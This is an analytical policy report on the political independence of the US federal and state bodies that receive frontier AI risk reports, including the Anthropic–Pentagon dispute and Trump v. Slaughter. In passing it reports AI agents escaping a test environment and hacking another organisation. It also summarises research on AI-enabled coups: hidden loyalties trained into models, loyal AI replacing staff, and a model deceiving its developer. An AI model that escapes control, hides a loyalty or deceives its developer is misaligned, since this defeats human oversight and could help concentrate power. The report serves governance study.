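# Political independence of the bodies that receive frontier AI reports

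## What a report to government can check, and how political leaders can stop it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, now send governments information about the dangers of those models. The recipients include a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, a part of the European Commission and an institute inside a British ministry. A president, governor or minister can dismiss the people who run many of these offices. This power could matter a great deal when a report concerns that leader's own use of AI, though it matters little when the report concerns a company's mistake.

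### What developers report, and why

Here, a report is any information a developer gives a public body about a model's risks, incidents, tests or safeguards, whether or not a law requires it. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Test results concern one model, such as how often it broke into a simulated company network. Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar events, according to Gold's CNN article on Washington's efforts to regulate AI, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Internal-use risk assessments cover models that a developer runs for its own staff, before release or without any release,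 and outsiders have few other ways to learn about these models.

Governments usually require reports so that they can check developers. A ministry can fine a company, or hold back a model, only if it knows there is a problem. Reports can also let other people check the government, though this purpose gets much less attention. Developers sell to armies, police forces and tax offices, and they know what their models do badly and what officials asked for in the contract talks. A finding that a model picks out the wrong targets concerns the army using it as much as the company that made it.

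Incumbents, meaning the political leaders who now control the executive branch, often have some motive to use a report that exposes a company. If a report exposes the incumbents themselves, they have more reason than anyone else to suppress it.

### Four steps and six levers

For a report to check a company or a government, the developer has to file it candidly, the receiving body (the public office that gets it) has to understand it, and someone has to act on it. A government that wants to discipline a company can do so without disclosing the report to anyone else. When the government itself is the subject, the most important step is getting the report's substance to someone outside the incumbents' control, such as a legislative committee, a court or the press, because incumbents will seldom act against themselves.

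Incumbent political leaders have six ways to influence a body that receives AI reports. Suppose a developer tells a government testing institute that the interior ministry uses its model to compile files on journalists, and that the model often confuses one person with another. The table shows how leaders could use each of the six to stop that report.

| Lever | What the incumbents do | Step that breaks |
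|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The minister sacks the institute's director a week after she asks the ministry for its logs | Acted on |
| Appointment or vacancy | The post stays empty, and an acting head who hopes for the job lets the file lie | Acted on |
| Instruction | The minister orders the institute to keep out of security matters | Acted on |
| Budget and staff | The institute loses the engineers who could have checked the error rate | Understood |
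| Reorganisation | The institute moves into the interior ministry, and the next developer with such a story keeps it vague | Filed candidly |
| Control of publication | Every finding now needs the minister's signature, and this one never gets it | Disclosed |

At least one of these has an American example. Gold reported that in May 2026, at the White House's request, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, deleted a notice about new testing agreements. How freely a US president may dismiss officials now depends on *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026.

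Political leaders can also influence a body without using their powers over it. A director who knows she can lose her post may never ask for the logs, and then there is no dismissal for researchers to count. This makes political influence hard to measure, a problem that affects nearly all the evidence on the subject.

Political leaders can also end the duty to report without interfering with the body that receives the reports. Protecting that body's officials doesn't help if developers no longer have to send them anything. On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded an order of President Biden's that had asked developers to evaluate their models and report on those with potential military applications, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

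### Independent on paper, in practice, and of whom

Formal independence is the independence a body has in law, through fixed terms for its officials, its own budget, freedom from instruction, and rules on dismissal. In the United States, the main distinction is between for-cause protection, under which an official can be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, and at-will removal, under which a policy disagreement is enough. Actual independence is how far a body decides and publishes without political direction in practice.

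A body's legal independence does not always match its independence in practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are multi-member bodies whose commissioners serve fixed terms, the standard American form of the independent agency. On Friday 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The nuclear commission turned down a request to use the company's model the next day because its use was prohibited, and within days the securities commission had issued instructions to remove it from its own site. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Choosing office software is very different from regulating, so this is weak evidence of how commissioners would treat an awkward report, but the agencies' formal status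 did not lead to even a short delay. A body with no legal protection, meanwhile, may act freely if its technical reputation makes it politically risky for a minister to pressure it.

Independence from politicians does not guarantee independence from industry. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines. A body that recruits from the developers and needs their permission to see a model could resist pressure from ministers and still be lenient with the companies. Protection from politicians might even make that worse, because a minister who answers to voters is one of the checks that can keep a regulator from getting too close to the firms it regulates. Axios reported that in spring 2026 the White House was considering a working group to design a process for vetting new models. The group would have been made up of technology executives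 and officials, so it would have been independent of neither industry nor politicians.

### The argument that the head of government may be the danger

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a state's own leaders could use AI to seize power, as could military officers and the heads of AI companies. Most writing on AI risk treats the state as the party that restrains others.

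Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has until now required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process the orders, and technicians have to keep the networks running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt collapses. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need for these people's consent. On this argument, three things would make a coup easier. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve an institution but in fact serves that person. And a small group could get sole access to capabilities that matter in a power struggle, such as cyber offence, weapons design or strategic planning, well before anyone else has them. A head of government is especially well placed to replace staff, because he already commands the army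 and the civil service and can order them to adopt the systems.

The paper's proposed remedies include having developers share information about what their models can do, how the models are meant to behave, and how the companies use their computing power. It also recommends giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. If the head of government is one of the suspects, a report sent only to his subordinates is in effect sent to him. But the paper is also concerned with company executives, and a strong office in the executive branch would be useful against one who plans to misuse his own firm's models. Sending reports to several recipients covers both cases, which a single well-chosen recipient may not.

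The argument depends on future AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, and on governments deploying it with few safeguards. Someone who doubts all of that can still accept the much weaker premise that incumbents will sometimes use AI in ways they would rather nobody examined. That premise is enough for the question about reports, and a case close to it occurred in 2026.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

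American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for the military always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked the company to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on those two uses.

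On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day deadline. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it, on the theory that the company was essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The president issued his order to all agencies the next day, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

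Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. In emails to the Department, Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a limit to "lawful" uses would exclude less than it seems to. He offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

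The government made a constitutional argument and a technical one. The constitutional argument was that decisions about war belong to the commander-in-chief and the officials who answer to him, and that a contractor that forbids certain uses holds a veto over those decisions. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington appeal, made the most defensible version of this argument. It said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". Under Secretary Emil Michael made the technical argument in a four-page memorandum. He described the model as a black box controlled by a hostile party, which might disable or alter it during an operation. He added that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operations, had questioned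 one use of its technology, and had grown hostile in the press.

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because two different procurement statutes were involved. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that by then the Department had backed away from the theory that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Department's remaining argument was about "trust". Lin found that officials had set out to punish the company for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment. She gave weight to an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

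The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the argument in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough justification. On 25 September the same two judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other statute. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, they found "ample support" for the Department's decision and held that Hegseth had broken no limit in the statute or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. On 20 November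 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's objection, that its model was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, is an ordinary test finding of the kind safety frameworks are meant to produce. If Anthropic had put it in a report, the report would have gone to an executive branch whose leaders were demanding the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, including choosing whom to kill.

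Developers' candour seems to suffer first. Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what dealing with the company might mean for them. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the episode threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The pressure came through procurement, not through a body that receives reports. Export controls can also be used this way. Gold reported that earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used one to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a time. So even if the officials who receive reports have complete job security, developers could be afraid to write candid ones. The parallel is limited, because the government punished a public stance and a refusal to sign, and a confidential filing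 might have angered nobody. But according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other developers' lawyers have presumably read the ruling the same way.

Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the military gives Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. If the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance the day after signing, Anthropic might never have found out. A developer's report can show what a model does badly and what officials asked for, but on military systems the developer mostly cannot see what officials then did with the model. To find out, a receiving body would need its own access to the government's deployments.

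Disclosure, however, partly worked, thanks to the courts. Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei are public because the company sued and the government had to produce its record. Federal judges' life tenure helped bring the facts out, but two courts still reached opposite conclusions on whether the government had violated the Constitution.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that a developer's report can check political leaders in office only if the body that receives it is independent of them. A stronger version is that this independence is also enough.

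It would count against the first claim if unprotected officials had received damaging information, acted on it or published it, and kept the ability to do so again. It would also count against the claim if the facts could get out without any protected official, for example through a legal duty to publish or to file with several bodies at once. A pattern of dismissals followed by softer findings or silence would support the claim, especially if similar bodies with protected heads carried on as before. The bolder version fails if protected bodies still neither act on reports nor publish them, if they lack the staff to understand them, or if developers stop writing candidly for reasons that no rule about dismissal can address. The Anthropic dispute already counts somewhat against the bolder version on that last point.

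A body's silence will be the hardest thing to interpret. If it has published nothing critical of the government, political leaders may be controlling it, or it may have received nothing worth publishing, and outsiders cannot tell which. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where someone knows independently what information the officials had, or where the officials' protection from political interference changed while their work stayed the same.

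## Who receives frontier AI reports in the United States

Since 2023, federal and state governments have created five arrangements for American developers to report to them. Two presidents each created one by executive order, the Commerce Department set up another through voluntary agreements, and California and New York passed laws creating the other two. No federal arrangement still in effect requires developers to report anything. California's law has bound developers since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

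### Mandatory reports to the Commerce Department, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the only binding federal duty to report in October 2023, with Executive Order 14110. He gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. A company had to describe its current and planned training runs, state who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and explain how it protected both (Federal Register, 2023). It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence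 "real or virtual events".

The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to prepare industry for the national defence. An earlier order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it published a draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months.

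Nearly all the reasons the bureau gave for wanting the information concern the government as a customer. Officials needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. They also wanted to be ready to act if the defence industry couldn't get the models it needed. Although the reports covered dangerous capabilities, their legal purpose was to help the state obtain and use AI. Hegseth relied on the same statute when he threatened in February 2026 to compel Anthropic to supply the military.

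The bureau promised to keep the filings confidential under section 705(d) of the Act, which bars disclosure unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. Biden's reporting provisions gave Congress no right to see the filings. A report that embarrassed a president would therefore have gone to his own appointee, and only the president could have released it.

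President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in a single document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The bureau's quarterly rule was still a proposal at the time. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the duty just as quickly, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

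### Testing by agreement at CAISI

The Commerce Department kept its testing centre after the revocation. It had set up the centre in NIST, its standards and measurement agency, shortly after Biden's order, and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI in June 2025. The centre has no statute of its own, so the Commerce Secretary can rename it, move it or give it different work without asking Congress.

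OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. The companies promised access to major new models before and after release, and the institute promised feedback on safety. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text. Under such agreements, the company mostly supplies access, and the centre's own staff produce the findings. This has an advantage over a mandatory form, because a company can describe a dangerous capability vaguely in a filing but has much less room to do so once government testers have measured it.

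A developer can withhold a model without breaking any law, and CAISI has no legal duty to publish its findings or report them to Congress. The president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at will, while CAISI's head answers to the Commerce Secretary. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre, it told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre's superiors also decide whether the public learns of an agreement, as the deleted notice of May 2026 showed.

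### The National Security Agency's new role

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading federal role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence service. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

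The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, and it may see a model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but Trump abandoned it in May. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the benchmarks and the framework.

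This arrangement is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the agency has to run its benchmarking process regardless. That seems right about the designation, which doesn't require the developer's consent. But a developer that declines to join the framework doesn't have to show the agency anything before release, and Trump expressly ruled out using the order to create a licensing or permit requirement.

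CAISI has a modest role, and the order does not name it. The Commerce Department takes part only through NIST's director, one of the officials the lead agencies must consult. A developer that wants to satisfy the White House now has to deal with an agency in the department that had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier. Other developers could reasonably wonder what that department would do with an unflattering result, or with a developer's objection to some military use.

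The president nominates the NSA's director, the Senate confirms the choice, and the president can dismiss the director at will, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025. Under the order, officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require anyone to publish them or send them to Congress. The Federal Register text includes the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so developers and citizens couldn't sue under it to get a result released.

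Congress may still learn of some findings through its two intelligence committees. A statute requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities, which include much of the NSA's work. It isn't clear that testing a company's model counts as an intelligence activity. If it does, a few members of Congress could learn of a finding in closed session, which is more than they have a right to demand from CAISI.

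### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and what they found. They publish these documents directly, without going through a government official. They may redact parts for reasons that include trade secrets and national security, but they must normally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

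Developers give other information to the state in confidence. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority such as the police. Large developers must also send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries may be the most valuable part of the law, since outsiders see so little of the models used internally.

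The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 8585* places the office "within the office of the Governor". The governor appoints its director with the state senate's consent and can dismiss the director at will. SB 53 does not require the office to hire people who understand AI models, so its ability to understand a report, the second of the four steps, depends on what the governor and the legislature choose to spend.

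The office also has to disclose little of what it receives. It must review incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it never has to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators are guaranteed only a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary, a year after the duty to report began. Because few companies run models this large, officials may have to leave out most of the details needed to understand an incident if they want to keep the companies anonymous.

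New York's legislators copied most of this but made some important changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the department's authority now extends to AI developers outside finance. The new office answers to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints with the state senate's consent and may dismiss at will.

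The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), makes large developers pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs. That should make the office harder to understaff than one whose funding competes with other public spending, such as fire engines, though the superintendent still decides whom to hire. The office can also add reporting requirements by rule, including what a developer must disclose after an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

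New York's yearly summary will go to the governor and eight named legislators, including the minority leaders of both chambers and the ranking members of the two technology committees, so the opposition gets its own copy. The summary is as anonymous as California's, and the first is due on 1 January 2028. As in California, the underlying reports are exempt from disclosure under the public records law. For the internal-use summaries, however, the New York State Senate bill cites the section on published frameworks instead of the section that creates the summaries, so a newspaper might be able to argue that they aren't exempt.

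Both the California and New York offices may let developers meet an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, even if the federal standard doesn't require reports to the state. New York requires developers that take this option to send the state office a copy of each incident report when they file it with the federal authorities, but California's law does not. If California's emergency office accepted a federal standard, a president's appointee might be the only official to receive the reports, and a later president could dismiss that person or withdraw the standard.

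In California and New York, the attorney general is the official best placed to resist a governor, because voters elect the attorney general separately and the governor cannot dismiss them. In California, only the attorney general can sue to collect SB 53's fines, though developers' safety staff can bring their own suits if a company breaks the law's whistleblower rules. The attorney general also receives warnings from those staff and may pass them to the legislature. In New York, the new office must "consider" sending incident reports to the attorney general. But neither state requires developers to file incident reports with the attorney general, who may therefore depend on a governor's appointee to learn about incidents.

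### Who controls the recipients

Each of the five recipients is, or answers to, a single official whom a president or governor can dismiss at will, and none is an independent commission. Biden's order encouraged independent regulatory agencies to contribute to risk assessments for critical infrastructure, but it didn't direct any of the developers' reports to them.

| Lever | 2023 order (ended January 2025) | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
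|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | President can dismiss the Commerce Secretary | President can dismiss NIST's director and the Commerce Secretary | President can dismiss the NSA's director | Governor can dismiss the emergency director | Governor can dismiss the superintendent |
| Appointment or vacancy | President, with the Senate | Commerce Secretary picks the centre's head | President, with the Senate | Governor, with the state senate | Governor, with the state senate |
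| Instruction | Department used powers the president had delegated | No legal bar | Director is under the Secretary of War | Office is part of the governor's office | Office reports to the superintendent |
| Budget and staff | Department's budget | NIST's budget | NSA's classified budget | State budget | Developers pay the costs; department hires |
| Reorganisation | President could change the recipient by order | Commerce Secretary can move or close the centre | President can change the recipient by order | Statute names the office | Statute names the department |
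| Control of publication | President alone could release confidential filings | Department decides | Benchmarks are classified | Office may pass reports on; yearly summary compulsory | Office may pass reports on; yearly summary compulsory |

The columns for the states look much like the federal ones, except that the governors of California and New York, rather than the president, can dismiss the officials who receive the reports. Neither governor can cancel the duty to report by signing an order, as Trump did in 2025, because repealing a statute takes legislation. A governor's at-will appointee might therefore be independent enough to receive a report about the federal government's conduct, especially if the governor and the president belong to different parties. The obstacle is that the two state laws limit what such a report can cover.

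### One incident through five channels

Suppose a federal law-enforcement agency asks a developer to adapt its model to read donation records and social media posts, rank the opposition party's organisers, and draft grounds for investigating those ranked highest. The developer's engineers adapt the model and find in tests that it often invents the grounds, but the agency uses it anyway. This case is unusually favourable to reporting because the developer knows both what the agency wanted and how badly the model does it.

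Under Biden's order, the engineers' work might have counted as an activity "related to training" a covered model. The company could then have had to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security as a training run, but the listed topics did not include who the customer was or what the customer wanted. Biden addressed the military and intelligence agencies' own uses of AI separately, in section 4.8 of the order, published in the Federal Register. There he told his staff to draft a memorandum with safeguards for uses that might affect Americans' rights, which left the executive branch to supervise itself. If the developer had volunteered the whole story, the information would have gone to the Commerce Secretary, who served under the same president as the agency that made the request.

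CAISI's testers could learn of the matter only if the developer chose to tell them. The invented grounds might interest them as a reliability problem, but political targeting is very different from the cyberattacks and biological weapons they focus on. A worried tester would have to report it to the same Commerce Secretary.

The framework under Executive Order 14409 would probably miss the incident, because the government examines a model's cyber skills before release and the abuse happens afterwards. If the agency had wanted to break into the organisers' phones, the NSA might have measured the model's ability to do that months earlier. The NSA would hold the result in a classified file, and as an intelligence agency it may want the same ability for its own work.

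In California, the facts have to fit the definition of a critical safety incident, and they don't. The AGORA text covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

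A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. An official who requests a list of opponents from a model and reads it is exercising human oversight, though not the kind the legislators intended.

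Even an incident on that scale might not count if the federal government was responsible. Both states exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" when they define catastrophic risk, probably because the Constitution doesn't let states regulate federal operations directly. But the exclusion removes much of the benefit of having a recipient whom the president can't dismiss. It also covers only "lawful" activity, a word that was central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer's lawyers would have to judge within 15 days, or 72 hours in New York, whether a secret federal operation was legal. Few would file a report if the Justice Department had told them that it was.

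California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy clause in the contract could therefore override the duty to report, at least if the conflict were direct enough. New York's bill contains no such exception, although federal secrecy law might have the same effect. The published documents wouldn't supply the missing information either. A developer has to list a model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use, but special terms for one government customer are not generally applicable.

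Of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described, a hidden loyalty comes closest to being reportable. A model that secretly served one politician might deceive its developer to avoid detection, and the developer would have to report the deception if it greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe. But if the developer's own executives had planted the loyalty, the model would have no need to deceive them, and the people responsible for filing the report would have a reason to conceal the loyalty.

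If a governor's own police force asked for the list instead, the federal exclusion would no longer apply. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion still would, so the developer would again have nothing it must report. A voluntary report would go to the governor's own office in California, or to the governor's appointee in New York.

One of the developer's engineers might have more success than the company. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of state or federal law, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from signing contracts that stop safety staff from making such disclosures. An engineer who thought the list illegal could take it to the elected attorney general, whom neither the president nor the governor can dismiss. But if the contract were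 classified, the engineer might risk federal prosecution.

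## When a US president may dismiss a regulator

None of the five American recipients of AI reports is an independent commission. Until the summer of 2026, Congress could have created one whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, as it had done for regulators of trade, labour relations and nuclear power. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, for any reason. The reasoning covers nearly every federal body that makes rules for companies or takes them to court. A body that only collects and publishes information might be exempt, though the justices left that unclear.

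### The postmaster and the commissioner

Article II of the Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He appoints senior officials with the Senate's consent. Impeachment is the only way of removing them that the Constitution mentions.

Both sides in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) discussed at length how earlier generations filled that gap, starting with the First Congress. In 1789 its members debated for days whether a president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss the head of a department, and they passed a law worded on the assumption that he could act alone. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, concluded that Congress can no more limit this power than it can limit the power to grant pardons. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the debate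 settled only whether the Senate has a say, and that nobody in 1789 voted on whether Congress could limit the reasons for a dismissal. Her reading of the debate seems stronger, since she could cite scholars who favour strong presidential control but nonetheless read it as she does.

The first major case concerned Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster, but Woodrow Wilson dismissed Myers without asking for it. Myers sued for his lost pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled against him. Taft reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, so he must be able to choose the people who act for him and to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Because the statute did not limit the reasons for dismissal,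 Taft did not need to decide whether Congress could limit them, although he wrote as if it could not.

William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. When Humphrey refused to resign, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor.

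The justices decided that Taft's rule did not apply because the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". When it decided what counted as unfair competition, it acted partly as a legislature and partly as a court. When it investigated a subject and reported on it at Congress's request, it helped Congress to legislate, which is close to what a body that receives AI reports would do. The justices also argued, on practical grounds, that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will. The case for independent recipients of AI reports rests on the same claim.

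Congress went on to create dozens of commissions on the FTC's model. Custom was enough to keep some of them independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute has never included a rule on dismissal, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence in *Slaughter* that this had generally not prevented the commission from being independent.

### How the exception shrank

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is the closest precedent for a body that receives a report accusing the officials in power. Congress had created an independent counsel to investigate alleged crimes by senior executive branch officials, and had barred the government from dismissing the counsel without cause. The Supreme Court upheld this protection 7–1. Chief Justice William Rehnquist set aside the labels "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and asked instead whether the protection kept the president from performing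 his constitutional duties.

The Court used this reasoning to uphold the independent counsel law, but it weakened *Humphrey's Executor* by conceding in a footnote that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, wrote that the majority had swept *Humphrey's Executor* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". The majority had not expressly overruled the case, however, and lower courts still considered themselves bound by it in 2025.

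From 2010 the Supreme Court refused to extend protection from dismissal without cause to new arrangements. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees company auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down this double layer of protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director.

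According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss officials at will remained by 2024. One covered expert commissions without substantial executive power, and the other covered "inferior officers", who have a superior below the president, if their duties were limited and they made no policy. In *Seila Law*, Roberts had suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's constitutional defect by putting a commission in charge of it, but he rejected that option six years later.

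### The order and the dismissals of 2025

In February 2025, without waiting for the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which, as Gorsuch described it, extended White House review to many independent agencies. For decades, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had reviewed other agencies' proposed regulations if they had significant economic effects. Among the six levers, the order is a form of instruction. It would apply most clearly to a rule that tells AI developers what to report, and less clearly to a factual account of an incident. A commissioner with secure tenure could have ignored the order and kept the job, but after *Slaughter*, a commissioner who ignored it would risk dismissal.

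Trump also dismissed dozens of members of independent commissions. People from at least eight agencies sued, and two of the cases quickly reached the Supreme Court. In one, Gwynne Wilcox challenged her removal from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law. The lower courts ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* still bound them, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the majority wrote that the president may dismiss without cause officers who use executive power "on his behalf", with a few exceptions allowed by earlier cases. The three dissenters called the Supreme Court's order "nothing short of extraordinary".

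Rebecca Slaughter's case followed the same course. Trump nominated her to the FTC in 2018. In March 2025 he dismissed her and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's other Democrat, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim that either had neglected a duty. A district court reinstated her, and the appeals court refused to intervene because it saw no prospect that the government would win. On 22 September the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement by six votes to three, without explanation (Dwyer, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*).

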